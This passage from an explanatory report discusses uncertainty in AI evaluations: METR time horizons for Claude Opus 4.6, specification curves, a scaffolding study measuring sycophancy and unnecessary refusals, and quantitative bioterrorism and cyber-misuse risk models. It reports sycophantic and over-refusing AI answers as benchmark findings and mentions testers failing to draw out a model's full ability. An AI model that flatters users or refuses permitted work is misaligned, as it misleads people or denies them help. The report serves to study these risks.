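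For the standard curve with all tasks, the correction is −36%, so exp(−b) is 0.64 and b is about 0.45. METR doubled the error variance by adding about as much error as it thinks the data already contain. This raised the estimated horizon by about 56% on average, and the middle 95% of results ranged from no change to an increase of 150%. METR assumes that removing the original errors would have the opposite effect, so it concludes that the true correction could be anything from zero to a 60% reduction.

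METR also tried capping every task's length at eight hours, which lowered recent models' 50% horizons by only 10 to 15%. The corrected columns therefore show one plausible size of correction.

METR also tried SIMEX with a fifth curve, LOESS, which assumes no overall shape. This produced no 50% horizon because the curve sometimes never crossed 50% when errors were added. An evaluator should keep such a cell in the table and mark it as failed. Linde and colleagues point out in *Making Uncertainty Visible* that researchers often switch settings without saying so when a calculation fails, although readers could learn from knowing where a method fails.

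### What METR makes of the variation

METR thinks that reasonable choices of method usually leave the estimate inside its 95% interval, and that task selection matters more than the analysis. It says the uncertainty from task selection is often a factor of two in both directions. Lee reports an interval of 5 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which contains the estimates in all 16 cells.

An assumption can matter a good deal even if it never moves the central estimate outside the original interval. All the cells are in the lowest part of that interval, between 5 and 12 hours, and each would have its own interval. METR calculated only central estimates for the corrected horizons, but an interval around 5 hours 9 minutes would almost certainly extend well below 5 hours.

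The grid also looks different for the 80% horizon. By the same arithmetic, the standard method gives about 1 hour 10 minutes, and the 16 cells range from about 51 minutes to 1 hour 36 minutes. Seven cells are above the reference cell and eight are below it. METR found that most reasonable alternatives lower the 50% horizon and many raise the 80% horizon, so an evaluator can't call the standard method generous or cautious without saying which horizon they mean.

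That second range could be wider if the grid included a Bayesian version of the time-horizon model. Barry, a statistician who does some work with METR, built one, and its 80% horizons for the strongest recent AI models were about twice as long as METR's.

### Why testing one assumption at a time misleads

Evaluators often check their assumptions one at a time, restoring each to its original setting before changing the next. This is quick, but it covers only the cells that differ from the reference cell in a single assumption.

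Using only private tasks lowers the headline time horizon for Claude Opus 4.6 by 40%, and correcting task lengths lowers it by 36%. If the two effects were independent, making both changes would give 11 h 59 min × 0.60 × 0.64, or about 4 hours 36 minutes. The grid cell with both changes gives 5 hours 20 minutes, a smaller reduction, because the effects overlap. METR found that errors in task length had little influence on the 50% horizons of models before Claude Opus 4.5, which were further from the top of the suite's range. Removing the public tasks also shortens the estimated horizon, so correcting task lengths probably has less effect after that.

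The mismatch is much larger when the slope is fixed. Fixing the slope alone lowers the headline by about 30%. Combining that with the 36% reduction from changing the task lengths predicts about 5 hours 20 minutes, but the actual cell is 7 hours 51 minutes. Combining all three changes predicts a little over three hours, but the grid has 5 hours 36 minutes. An evaluator who reported the product of the separate effects as a worst case would give a figure far below every cell in the table.

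The overlap makes the choice of curve matter less once the correction is applied. With all tasks and no correction, the longest horizon from the four curves is 43% longer than the shortest. The correction reduces the gap to 15%, and with private tasks as well it is 9%. The fixed-slope curve gives the shortest horizon in both uncorrected columns and the longest in both corrected ones. Someone who is confident in the correction can therefore stop arguing about the curve, which testing one assumption at a time would not have shown.

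The same problem arises when evaluators decide which choices to include. METR tried several other changes, such as dropping its shortest tasks, and left out the details because each moved the horizon by less than 10%. Leaving out minor choices keeps a grid readable, but METR judged each change on its own, and a choice that makes little difference in the reference cell could still matter in another.

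### Multiverse analysis and specification curves

Psychologists and statisticians developed this approach in response to results that other researchers could not reproduce. Steegen et al. (2016) introduced multiverse analysis, in which researchers repeat an analysis on every data set that reasonable processing choices could produce, to show how robust the result is and which choices it depends on.

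Their example was a pair of studies that claimed a link between women's fertility during the menstrual cycle and their religious and political views. In the first study, 275 women answered questions about their religiosity, cycle and relationships. The original researchers reported that fertility had opposite effects on the religiosity of single women and women in relationships, with a p-value of 0.012. A p-value is the probability of a result at least this extreme if there were no real effect, and researchers conventionally call a result significant if its p-value is below 0.05.

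Steegen et al. identified five choices in preparing the data. For example, the original researchers had counted women who were "dating or involved with only one partner" as single, but they could have counted them as being in a relationship or left them out. There were five ways to define high fertility, two ways to predict the next period, three ways to classify relationships, three rules for excluding irregular cycles and two for excluding women who were unsure of their dates. These make 5 × 2 × 3 × 3 × 2 = 180 combinations. Steegen et al. removed 60 of them as inconsistent because one step used a woman's reported cycle length and another used the length calculated from her dates.

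Only 7 of the remaining 120 combinations gave a significant result. The published finding was calculated correctly from one reasonable data set, but a reader who saw only that calculation would not have known how fragile the finding was.

Where possible, Steegen et al. took the alternative options from earlier papers by the same research group. Evaluators of AI models can do much the same. If a method appears in a METR report or in another group's serious published reanalysis, that is evidence that someone would defend it for reasons other than its result.

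A large multiverse doesn't fit in a table, so Simonsohn and colleagues proposed the specification curve in 2020. Researchers compute every specification that is justified, valid and not redundant, then plot the estimates from smallest to largest. Marks below each estimate show the choices that produced it. Simonsohn and colleagues also proposed a statistical test of the whole set of results.

Simonsohn and colleagues' best-known example is a claim that hurricanes with feminine names kill more people. Linde, Sun and Chan (2026) recount in *IPMAN* that the analysis had 1,728 specifications and that the claim depended on choices such as whether to remove outliers. Simonsohn and colleagues couldn't fit all the specifications legibly in one figure, so they plotted 250. A grid of 16 cells is small enough to show in full, but it covers fewer choices.

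### *Safety Under Scaffolding*

*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026), a large study, used specification curves to examine whether models' scores on safety benchmarks change when the models run inside a scaffold. The benchmarks measure social bias, truthfulness, unnecessary refusals and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). They do not measure dangerous capabilities, but the problem of choosing an analysis is the same.

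Gringras tested six models in four set-ups and scored 60,112 answers. In the baseline, the model answered directly. In ReAct, it could reason in steps and use simple tools. In the multi-agent set-up, a second copy of the model criticized the answer before the first copy revised it. In map-reduce, the model split each question into parts, answered them separately and combined the answers.

The share of safe answers was 75.9% for direct answers, 75.1% for ReAct, 75.0% for multi-agent and 68.6% for map-reduce. To see whether these differences depended on the analysis, Gringras computed 18 primary specifications from three choices:

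- which benchmarks to include (all four, all except sycophancy, or all except the refusal benchmark)
- which models to include (all six, all except Claude Opus 4.6, or all except DeepSeek V3.2)
- whether to count unreadable answers as unsafe or discard them

Map-reduce significantly reduced measured safety in all 18 specifications. The odds of a safe answer with map-reduce were 0.51 to 0.73 times those for direct answers. The multi-agent result was significant in 15 specifications and the ReAct result in 12.

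A broader exploratory analysis varied nine choices across 384 specifications. Map-reduce lowered the odds of a safe answer in 249 of the 256 specifications that included it, and the reduction was significant in 233. The multi-agent result was much less stable. The main analysis found a small reduction in safety, but 74.2% of the exploratory specifications found a significant improvement. Reporting either analysis alone would have hidden this disagreement.

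The map-reduce result is the stable one, but its stability reveals little about its cause. Most of the questions were multiple choice, and when map-reduce split them up, the parts usually lacked the answer options. Gringras restored the options on 200 questions, which recovered between 40% and 91% of the drop for four of the five models tested and none for Llama 4 Maverick. Much of the drop therefore seems to come from how the scaffold altered the test. None of the 18 specifications could have revealed this because they all used the same altered questions.

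All 18 specifications also included the bias and truthfulness benchmarks, where map-reduce lowered scores the most. It raised the refusal score by 8.4 points and made almost no difference to sycophancy on average. A grid that included specifications with only the refusal and sycophancy benchmarks would have given a different answer. The sycophancy average is also misleading, because Claude Opus 4.6 lost 16.8 points under map-reduce while Llama 4 gained 18.8.

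Some choices outside the primary grid had larger effects than those inside it. When Gringras asked matched questions in open-ended form instead of multiple choice, safety scores rose by about 5 to 20 points, although a difference in scoring method may explain part of the gap. Replacing the AI judge with a keyword search would have created, reversed or overstated four of the study's five exploratory findings.

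### Who chooses the grid?

These omissions support the most common objection to scenario grids, that the analyst decides what goes in. An evaluator can make a result look solid by varying only choices that barely affect it, or cast doubt on it by adding extreme ones. Rohrer, Hullman and Gelman, in *What's a multiverse good for anyway?*, describe two teams that ran specification curves on the same three data sets about teenagers' well-being and their use of digital technology. One team concluded that any association was small. The other disputed some of the first team's choices and found a substantial negative association for girls who used social media.

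The usual advice is to publish the list of options before computing anything. Linde and colleagues recommend this in *Making Uncertainty Visible* because selecting the important combinations can itself shape the result. Registering the list in advance makes later changes visible but doesn't prevent them. Gringras registered a plan for roughly 1,000 to 2,000 specifications and then ran 18 and 384. The paper lists this reduction among its departures from the plan.

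Someone other than the analyst can also screen the options. In *When AI Analysts Disagree*, Gao and Xiao (2026) divided the work among AI agents. One listed the possible choices in a published study, a second judged whether each was valid, a third ran the valid combinations, and a fourth checked the code. The second agent made its decisions before any estimate existed, so it couldn't favor options for their results. The process produced 1,755 estimates across ten studies. In three of those studies, the second agent rejected the option behind the study's headline result.

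That is a safeguard against picking options for their results, and it cost only tens of dollars per study, but it doesn't settle which options are valid. In a pilot with 150 AI agents, Gao and Xiao found that different Claude models consistently preferred particular measures, and that the agents together considered a narrower range of methods than human researchers. For a dangerous-capability evaluation, it would be safer to let outside critics add options as well.

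A related objection is that including weak specifications in the grid makes a result look less certain than it is. In the extreme case, Ganslmeier and Vlandas analyzed political science research using 3.6 billion specifications and concluded that many findings lacked robustness. Linde and colleagues report in *IPMAN* that Auspurg found many of the specifications unjustified, some because they violated the assumptions of the statistical method. When she removed most of these, the results became more stable. Rohrer and colleagues add that the original analysis mixed uncertainty about the answer with uncertainty about the question.

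Padding is easier to spot in a small grid, where the evaluator can give a reason for every option. The weakest part of the Claude Opus 4.6 grid is probably the private-task half, because METR itself thinks the results on the public tasks are legitimate. Because each result appears next to its assumptions, a reader who agrees with METR can ignore the eight private-task cells and use the remaining range of 6 hours 49 minutes to 11 hours 59 minutes.

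### Why the range is not a probability interval

The range "5 to 12 hours" runs from the lowest to the highest result in the 16 cells, which doesn't make it very probable that the true horizon lies inside it. Unlike a bootstrap interval, a grid has no stated rate of covering the right answer. The range depends on which options somebody included, and adding one can only widen it or leave it unchanged. All the options could also share the same mistake. The 16 cells reuse the same runs of Claude Opus 4.6, so their agreement isn't independent confirmation.

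Counting cells is no better, because the result depends on which corrections the grid includes. Suppose a developer cares whether the 50% horizon exceeds eight hours, an illustrative threshold. It does in 4 of the 16 cells, which might suggest a 25% chance. If METR added a second correction for task lengths that gave results similar to the first, the grid would have 24 cells and the share would fall to about 17%, even though nobody had learned anything new about the model.

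Rohrer and colleagues pass on a name for this mistake, the "illusion of probability", and another way to read the results. If every specification is justified, any result that appears even once is possible, however many cells give a different one. They admit that people find this unattractive because it often leaves them without a clear conclusion. The rule is still sound for safety decisions, because if one defensible set of assumptions puts a model over a threshold, the other 15 cells don't show that those assumptions are false.

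Counting significant results can also make a trivial difference look like a reversal. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, ReAct lowered the safety score by a statistically significant 0.8 points. Without Claude Opus 4.6, the reduction was 0.5 points and no longer significant. This would count as a reversal, although both reductions were within the two-point margin that Gringras had registered as too small to matter.

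### A summary of the estimates or a search for causes?

In 2026 several researchers questioned what a multiverse analysis is for. *IPMAN*, by Linde and colleagues, describes two positions. On the estimate-centric view, the collection of results is meaningful by itself, so researchers can summarize its spread or count the significant results. On the specification-centric view, each result is meaningful only together with the choices that produced it. The paper cites a review by Modrák which found that about a quarter of multiverse analyses take the estimate-centric approach.

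Both views go back to the founders of these methods. Simonsohn and colleagues wanted a joint statistical test across all specifications. Steegen et al. said that a multiverse doesn't produce a single value, but also suggested ways to calculate one, such as averaging the p-values. Rohrer and colleagues, one of whom co-wrote the 2016 multiverse paper, see the method mainly as a tool for reflection and criticism. They accept that it can persuade readers when the results agree, but doubt it can settle a question when researchers don't know which analysis is right.

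Linde and colleagues side with the specification-centric view and propose a decision tree that keeps only the most influential choices. Gao and Xiao's pilot supports this approach. Their 150 AI agents analysed the same stock-market data, but their estimates of the trend in trading volume varied widely. The choice between measuring volume in dollars and in shares accounted for 95% of that variation, which an average or a histogram of the estimates would not have shown.

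The Claude Opus 4.6 grid is also more informative when read this way. Rather than report that 4 of 16 cells exceed eight hours, an evaluator can report that the horizon exceeds eight hours with any of the four curves, but only if the public tasks are included and the recorded task lengths are taken at face value. On this question, METR would therefore learn more from investigating contamination and the true lengths of the long tasks than from further work on the choice of curve.

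The estimate-centric view is still partly right, because a developer may have to decide about safeguards before anyone can do that work. If every defensible cell is on the same side of the threshold, the developer can act without settling the dispute over assumptions. For Claude Opus 4.6, this would be true with a threshold of two hours but not with one of eight. When defensible cells fall on both sides, the developer needs something the grid doesn't provide, either probabilities for the rival assumptions or a way to decide without them.

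## From test scores to estimates of harm

A scenario grid for a time horizon gives every result in hours, but a developer deciding on safeguards needs to know about harm. Getting from one to the other takes a risk model, a calculation that combines the test result with assumptions about who might misuse the AI and what damage they could do. A common form is

expected harm per year = number of actors × attempts per actor × chance that an attempt succeeds × damage per success

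Murray, Barrett and colleagues use this form in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025). They work at SaferAI, which studies how to manage AI risks. They object that developers' safety frameworks set thresholds for capability, which is only the source of a risk.

A test score mostly informs the third factor. But AI could also lead more people to attack, let each of them try more often, or make a successful attack more damaging. The analyst has to estimate those effects some other way. Because the factors multiply, modest increases in each can greatly increase expected harm. If AI raised each of the four by 50%, expected harm would be about five times as high (1.5⁴ ≈ 5.1).

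The errors in the four factors multiply too. Suppose an analyst knows each factor only to within a factor of three in either direction. If all four values are too high, or all are too low, the estimate could be wrong by a factor of 81. If the errors are independent, the combined 95% range is roughly a factor of nine in either direction.

### Righetti's model of a lone attacker

Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, built a risk model for one narrow danger: an individual or a group of up to five people who cause an epidemic with an engineered virus. He counts an outbreak as an epidemic if it kills more than 10,000 people within three years. Righetti works at GovAI, a nonprofit that researches AI governance. His model multiplies six factors:

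- the number of people with the relevant education and enough money
- the share who could make a known virus in a laboratory
- the share of those who would not be caught or otherwise stopped
- the share who would try in a given year
- the chance that an attack grows into an epidemic
- the number of deaths if it does

The evidence is good for the first and last factors, because governments count graduates and historians have studied natural pandemics, but poor for the share who would try. Righetti used terrorist cases and a survey of forecasters to estimate how long an attacker would persist, then checked the estimate against data on diets, New Year's resolutions and gym memberships.

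He compares today's risk with two hypothetical scenarios, neither of which includes added safeguards. In the first, a randomized trial finds that AI raises the share of people who can make an influenza virus within three months by 10 percentage points, among those with a bachelor's degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics (STEM). A panel of judges also rates AI-assisted attack plans as satisfactory. The second scenario adds AI or other tools that help to find new viruses.

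| | Baseline | Laboratory and planning help | Virus discovery as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly probability of an epidemic | 0.15% (0.02 to 1.4) | 1.0% (0.15 to 13) | 1.3% (0.17 to 15) |
| Expected deaths per year | 2,000 (146 to 35,000) | 14,000 (1,200 to 305,000) | about 50,000 (3,000 to 984,000) |

The brackets show 90% credible intervals, meaning Righetti thinks each range has a 90% chance of containing the true value. He values the 12,000 extra deaths a year in the first scenario at about $100 billion.

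In the deaths row, the baseline figure of 2,000 is the median of Righetti's simulated results. That is why it differs from 3,750, which is 0.15% of his central figure of 2.5 million deaths in an epidemic. A few very bad outcomes pull the mean far above the median. If the results roughly follow a log-normal distribution, the intervals imply means about four times as high as the medians, or around 8,000 deaths a year at baseline and nearly 60,000 in the first scenario. Anyone weighing the cost of safeguards against expected deaths would want the mean.

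### What changes between the columns

Righetti's central values show where the increase comes from. An arrow marks a value that changes between the baseline and the first scenario.

| Group | People | Could make the virus | Not caught or stopped | Would try in a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory biology PhDs | 150,000 | 20% → 40% | 67% | 0.3 per million |
| STEM graduates | 20 million | 1% → 11% | 26% | 0.03 → 0.06 per million |
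| Others | 200 million | 0.1% → 1% | 26% | 0.01 → 0.02 per million |

For PhDs at baseline, multiplying across the row gives 150,000 × 20% × 67% × 0.3 per million, or about 0.006 attacks a year. The three groups together make about 0.008. Righetti gives each attack a 20% chance of becoming an epidemic, so the yearly probability is about 0.16%, very close to the 0.15% from his full simulation. (His summary gives 33% where this table has 26%, but 26% comes closer to his totals.)

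The changes can then be added one after another:

| Change | Yearly probability of an epidemic |
|---|---|
| None | 0.16% |
| STEM graduates' laboratory success rises from 1% to 11% | 0.47% |
| The other two groups' laboratory success rises too | 0.69% |
| STEM graduates and others become twice as likely to try | 1.14% |

The hypothetical laboratory trial would measure only the first of these changes, which roughly triples the risk. The rest of the sevenfold increase comes from Righetti's judgement that an AI able to help graduates would also help other people, and that more people would try if they knew it worked. The planning test in the scenario's definition doesn't change any of the numbers, because he assumes that better plans would help attackers about as much as the lower ability of the newly capable people would hinder them.

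Here, changing assumptions one at a time can make their combined effect look too small, whereas in the Claude Opus 4.6 grid the separate effects overstated it. Righetti finds that expected deaths stay below 10,000 a year if only STEM graduates' laboratory success is raised to 10%, and below 33,000 if only the share who would try is raised to one in a million. With both changes, expected deaths exceed 100,000 a year.

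### What the intervals leave out

Each column assumes a different level of AI capability. To calculate the intervals, Righetti gave each of the six factors a range of values. A computer then drew a value from each range and multiplied the six values together, repeating this 100,000 times, a method called Monte Carlo simulation. The intervals therefore cover uncertainty about the factors' values (parameter uncertainty), as he judges it.

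All the columns and intervals assume the same model structure. Every draw multiplies the same six factors and applies the same chance of an epidemic to all three groups, although the experts and forecasters who reviewed the work mostly thought this chance differs between groups. Every draw also leaves out state programmes, larger groups, non-contagious agents such as anthrax, and chemical weapons. Righetti says his figures may be better seen as a lower bound on the total biological risk from AI with these capabilities. An evaluator who quotes "0.15% to 13%" as the uncertainty about AI and biological weapons would be applying the interval to a much broader question than the one Righetti answered.

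Six subject-matter experts and five superforecasters (people with a strong forecasting record) reviewed the model and gave their own estimates. Their median yearly probability rose from 0.1% (0.01% to 1%) at baseline to 0.6% (0.1% to 3.3%) in the first scenario, and their median for expected deaths rose from 2,000 to 8,000. The abstract on the web page for the study, GovAI's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, gives the rise from 0.1% to 0.6% as Righetti's own conclusion, so readers may see either pair of figures.

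This agreement is weaker support than it looks. The reviewers had read a draft with Righetti's reasoning and estimates, which could have drawn their answers towards his. The medians also don't show how much individuals disagreed. For several factors, some reviewers' 90% ranges did not overlap. Combining medians can also produce odd results. In the first scenario, the six experts' median probability of an epidemic tripled from 0.2% to 0.6%, but their median for expected deaths rose only from 5,000 to 7,000.

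In a larger survey, 46 experts and 22 superforecasters who had not seen Righetti's estimates gave their probability that a virus design capable of starting an epidemic already exists. People in both groups tended to give either a low probability or a high one. Righetti gave this part of the survey little weight and relied mostly on private conversations with experts. His estimate of a 20% chance that an attack becomes an epidemic, with a range of 10 to 40%, is a compromise that both the people who answered low and those who answered high might reject.

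### Placing a real trial in a column

Righetti defined his first scenario by the result of a trial that nobody had run. In 2026, Hong and colleagues published a randomized trial in which 153 novices attempted laboratory work, some with access to AI models from mid-2025 and some with only the internet. On the primary endpoint, the trial's main outcome measure, 5.2% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 6.6% of the internet group. If the groups were about equal in size, four people succeeded in the AI group and five in the internet group.

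With so few successes, the trial is compatible with a wide range of effects. A standard approximation puts the 95% interval for the difference at about −10 to +7 percentage points. Righetti's scenario requires a gain of 10 points, which is above that range. The trial is therefore evidence that AI models from mid-2025 fell short of his threshold, at least for people and tasks like those in the trial.

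But that does not show that the AI models gave no help. Hong and colleagues also fitted a statistical model and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62. The interval includes a moderate reduction, no effect and a large increase. The estimate is also weaker evidence than the primary endpoint because they chose the analysis after seeing the data. Still, it suggests that the AI models might have helped with individual tasks even though no more people completed the full set.

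To use the trial in Righetti's model, an evaluator would have to decide how its result carries over to his 1% success rate for STEM graduates. The following illustrative calculation changes only that rate:

| Reading of the trial | STEM graduates' success | Yearly probability of an epidemic |
|---|---|---|
| Ratio of the two groups on the primary endpoint | 0.8% | 0.16% |
| 1.4 times, applied once | 1.4% | 0.17% |
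| 1.4 times for each of three required tasks | 2.7% | 0.22% |
| Upper end of the difference, +7 points | 8% | 0.38% |
| Righetti's threshold, +10 points | 11% | 0.47% |

The third row assumes that the tasks are independent and that AI helps equally with each. The fourth row is high because it adds percentage points instead of multiplying. Adding seven points to the internet group's 6.6% would roughly double its success rate, but adding them to Righetti's 1% multiplies it by eight. The trial cannot show which method is right, because the two baselines measure different things. Righetti's 1% allows for attackers who give up. He thinks only about a third of those who put in a month's effort would last three months. Volunteers in an organised trial have different reasons to continue, and more support.

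For this reason, it would be better to treat laboratory success as a number that readers can vary than to ask which column a trial belongs in. Righetti published an interactive version of his model that allows this. The trial still did not test the AI models of 2026, and no calculation can make up for that.

### SaferAI's models of cyber attack

Cyber attacks are common, so analysts have more data on them, but the chain from a test score to harm is just as long. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, December 2025) presents nine risk models, ranging from amateur phishing to state espionage. Each uses the four-factor formula above and measures harm in dollars. The chance of success is itself a product of probabilities, because an attacker must complete every step in a sequence.

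To connect these factors to AI capability, the study used Cybench, a benchmark of 40 hacking-competition tasks, and BountyBench, a benchmark of 40 real software vulnerabilities. The researchers ranked the tasks by difficulty and selected five from each benchmark. For each selected task, they asked experts what value each factor would have if attackers had an AI that could solve tasks up to that difficulty but none harder. An analyst can use the resulting table to look up the level of risk for a given score.

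This use of expert judgement is called expert elicitation, which is unrelated to eliciting an AI model's abilities. The researchers approached 43 cyber security experts, and nine gave estimates for the model of ransomware attacks on small companies, one of the nine models. Each gave a best guess, a lowest and highest plausible value, and their confidence that the truth lay between the two. They then discussed their answers and estimated again. With ten factors and five capability levels, each expert had to give about 50 sets of estimates, which could take weeks of part-time work.

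The researchers did not have the resources to repeat this for all nine models, so they also used simulated experts. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 five descriptions of cyber security specialists and asked it to answer as each one. For eight of the nine models, the estimates of AI's effect come only from these simulated experts, though one human expert checked the estimates for implausible values.

The best AI models of October 2025 increased the estimated risk in seven of the nine scenarios, most of all in amateur phishing. An AI that could solve every task in both benchmarks increased it further. The reason for the increase varied across the scenarios. AI sometimes raised the number of attacks and sometimes their chance of success or the damage they did.

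In the other two scenarios, espionage by states and ransomware attacks on large companies, AI appeared to lower the risk. The simulated experts argued that current AI tools could slow down or mislead skilled attackers. But the researchers also found that the baseline ranges were often lopsided, with a long tail of very high values, while the simulated experts tended to give narrower, more symmetric ranges. Cutting off the tail lowers the mean even if the best guess stays the same, so part of the apparent reduction comes from how the simulated experts expressed uncertainty.

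### Wider human estimates, narrower simulated ones

In almost every scenario, estimates of total risk were less certain for more capable AI. For ransomware attacks on small companies, as the benchmark tasks got harder, the human experts disagreed more about the number of attackers and the damage, but no more about the chance of success at each step. The researchers note that a probability cannot exceed one, which limits how far experts can differ, but the number of attackers has no such limit.

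The simulated experts showed no such pattern. Their probability estimates were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but their quantity estimates were up to 70% lower. These differences compounded in the model, so the increase in total risk calculated from the human experts' estimates was in some cases more than ten times as large. The simulated experts also disagreed less with each other and sometimes gave a lower risk for a more capable AI, which makes little sense.

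All five simulated experts are the same language model with different instructions, so they probably share many of the same errors. Their narrower spread therefore doesn't indicate greater certainty. An evaluator who replaced human experts with simulated ones to save money could report a lower risk with a smaller error bar without learning anything new.

Murray and colleagues weighted all experts equally. For each simulated result, a computer picked one expert at random and drew a value for every factor from that person's ranges. Keeping one person's answers together makes sense because someone who expects many attackers may also expect more damage. Together, the results are a mixture of nine individual views, and one extreme view can raise the mean a lot.

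Weighting experts equally avoids an argument about whose opinion counts most, but it is still a choice. One expert gave the same answer for every level of AI capability. Another gave a value that was a third of the baseline, apparently without noticing. Equal weighting counts these answers as much as any others. The researchers also measured whether each expert gave wider ranges when they were further from the group's average. The correlation varied from 0.08 to 0.8, so some experts adjusted their stated confidence for disagreement much more than others. The researchers did not use these correlations to set weights, and they would have been a doubtful basis for doing so, since the whole group could be wrong.

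The models omit several things that could matter more than the weights. They assume that attackers have full access to the AI despite any safeguards, and that defenders do not adapt. Murray and colleagues explain in their paper on the method that such models usually include a term for routes to success that the analyst has not thought of, and that they set this term to zero for simplicity. The models also do not link the number of attackers to the chance of success, although easier attacks should attract more people. If testers fail to draw out an AI's full ability, the estimates in every scenario will be too low.

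The researchers recommend against using the exact numbers for decisions at this stage, but they think the results can still help with comparisons, such as which risks to address first. Even that claim is slightly too strong for the nine scenarios as they stand, because the ranking depends almost entirely on simulated experts whose ranges alone are wide enough to turn an increase into a decrease.

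The error bars in this study also mean something different from those in Righetti's. His intervals cover 90% of the simulated results, while SaferAI's charts of total risk show only the middle 50%. For the human experts, the mean lies above the top of SaferAI's bar.

### Do numbers built on judgement mislead?

Critics of such models argue that a figure like 0.15% looks like a measurement when it is mostly opinion. The history of terrorism forecasting gives them some support. Righetti himself points out that Bunn and Mueller used similar models of nuclear terrorism and reached very different conclusions. Forecasters of very rare events also get little feedback, so nobody can easily tell which of them to trust.

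Murray and colleagues reply that numbers show exactly where experts disagree, while two people who both call a risk "significant" may not notice that they disagree. Righetti's review partly supports this. The median superforecaster put the share of STEM graduates who would attempt an attack about three times as high as he did, and both groups of reviewers thought people without a degree were more likely to be stopped. These are specific disputes that someone could investigate. The reviewers' ranges widened from about a factor of ten for the number of capable people to a factor of 1,000 for expected deaths, so the final figure is far less certain than the estimates behind it.

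A small test also suggests that experts do not simply accept the numbers they are given. The SaferAI researchers asked one cyber security expert to review 12 probabilities, after secretly falsifying three of them and the reasons given for them. He objected to all three. The test covered only one person and three false values, and false values closer to the truth might have been harder to catch.

Another argument for numerical estimates is that people can check them against events. If a model predicts ten times as much damage from ransomware and yearly losses do not change, the model is probably wrong. This works much less well for epidemics. The chance of ten years without an epidemic is 98.5% if the yearly probability is 0.15%, and still about 90% if it is 1%. A decade without one would therefore provide almost no evidence about which figure was right.

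The reply to the critics is stronger for disputes about the value of a factor than for structural uncertainty. Righetti's reviewers could give a final estimate that departed from the model, but most stayed fairly close to it, and all had worked through the same six factors first. Someone who thinks those are the wrong factors has nowhere in the table to say so. The reply also works only if researchers publish the individual estimates, as Righetti did in anonymous form. A reader who sees only that the median rose from 0.1% to 0.6% cannot tell whether the 11 reviewers nearly agreed or held opposite views.

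## Weighted averages of models

When SaferAI estimated the damage from ransomware, each of its nine experts supplied about a ninth of the simulated results. An evaluator can combine rival statistical models in the same way through model averaging, which gives each model's result a weight, with the weights summing to one. The weights reflect a judgement of how plausible each model is, so readers get a single result instead of a scenario grid whose cells they have to judge themselves.

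### The mixture formula

Suppose several models describe the same unknown quantity y, such as a time horizon. Model k gives y the probability distribution pₖ(y) and has the weight wₖ. The averaged distribution, which statisticians call a mixture, is

p(y) = Σ wₖ pₖ(y)

To draw a value from the mixture, a computer picks a model at random, with probability equal to its weight, and then draws a value from that model's distribution. If model k has mean μₖ and variance σₖ², the mixture has mean μ = Σ wₖμₖ and

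total variance = Σ wₖσₖ² + Σ wₖ(μₖ − μ)²

The first sum is the average variance within the models, and the second is the variance between them. *An ensemble-based approach for multi-fidelity emulation and adaptive sampling* (2026) attributes the within-model part to a lack of data and the between-model part to structural disagreement. It uses the between-model part to decide where to collect data next. An evaluator could similarly add tasks of the lengths at which rival success curves disagree most.

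An evaluator who averages only the models' point estimates leaves out the uncertainty that comes from differences between the models. Suppose two equally weighted models give horizon estimates of 6 and 12 hours, each with a normal distribution and a standard deviation of 2 hours. The average is 9 hours, and using only the within-model spread gives a 95% range of about 5 to 13 hours. That range leaves out most of the variance, because the within-model variance is 4 and the between-model variance is 9. The 95% range for the mixture of the two distributions is about 2.7 to 15.3 hours.

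Chaudhuri, Dustin and Clarke (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification Via the Posterior Predictive Variance*, derive such splits of the variance by treating which model is right as another unknown. The between-model variance is then the average amount by which the total variance would fall if we learned which model was right. They also show that when there are several unknowns, the share of the variance attributed to each can depend on the order in which the analyst accounts for them. An evaluator who reports that the choice of curve explains a fifth of the variance should therefore state the order used.

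As with GPT-5.6 Sol's horizons, an average makes sense only if every model describes the same quantity. Banner and Higgs (2017) point out that the meaning of a regression coefficient can depend on the other variables in the model, so an average of coefficients across models may mean little.

### When the answer depends on the scale

Point estimates also have to be averaged on some scale, and the choice can decide the result. METR's headline 50% horizon for Claude Opus 4.6 is 11 h 59 min. The grid cell that uses only private tasks and corrects for errors in task length gives 5 h 20 min. Suppose an evaluator accepts both as estimates of one quantity and weights them equally. In minutes,

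arithmetic mean = (719 + 320) / 2 ≈ 520, or 8 h 40 min

geometric mean = √(719 × 320) ≈ 479.7, or just under 8 hours

If the threshold were 8 hours, the model would cross it on the arithmetic mean but not on the geometric mean. The arithmetic mean reaches 8 hours when the headline figure has a weight of 40%, and the geometric mean reaches it at a weight of slightly more than 50%.

The geometric mean, which comes from averaging logarithms, is a reasonable choice here because METR's success curve depends on the logarithm of task length, errors in task length multiply, and METR already takes the geometric mean of human times. But if the harm a developer cares about rises in proportion to the horizon in hours, expected harm depends on the arithmetic mean. An evaluator could also average the predicted success rates at each task length. With slopes taken from METR's 50% and 80% horizons, the averaged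 success rate falls to 50% at about 7.5 hours, which gives a third estimate of the horizon.

Averaging the whole distributions avoids much of this trouble. As an illustration, we can treat METR's interval of 5 to 66 hours for the headline figure as a bell-shaped distribution of the logarithm of the horizon. METR computed no interval for the other figure, so we assume the same relative spread. The chance that the horizon exceeds 8 hours is then about 73% under the headline analysis and 27% under the other, and the average is 50%. This average is the same in hours or logarithms, because a horizon above 8 hours is above that threshold on either scale.

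This mixture has a median of about 8 hours and a mean of nearly 11, so two evaluators who agree on the mixture could still report different "averages". For a threshold, the probability of exceeding it is more useful to report than either average.

### Where the weights come from

| Source of weights | What a weight represents | Must the true model be on the list? |
|---|---|---|
| Bayes' rule | The probability that the model is true, given the data | Yes |
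| Held-out data | How useful the model is for prediction | No |
| Expert judgement | Someone's belief that the model is right | Yes, unless the experts reserve some probability for "none of these" |
| Equal weights | No preference among the listed models | Yes, if readers take the weights as probabilities |

Bayes' rule gives

wₖ = p(data | Mₖ) p(Mₖ) / Σⱼ p(data | Mⱼ) p(Mⱼ)

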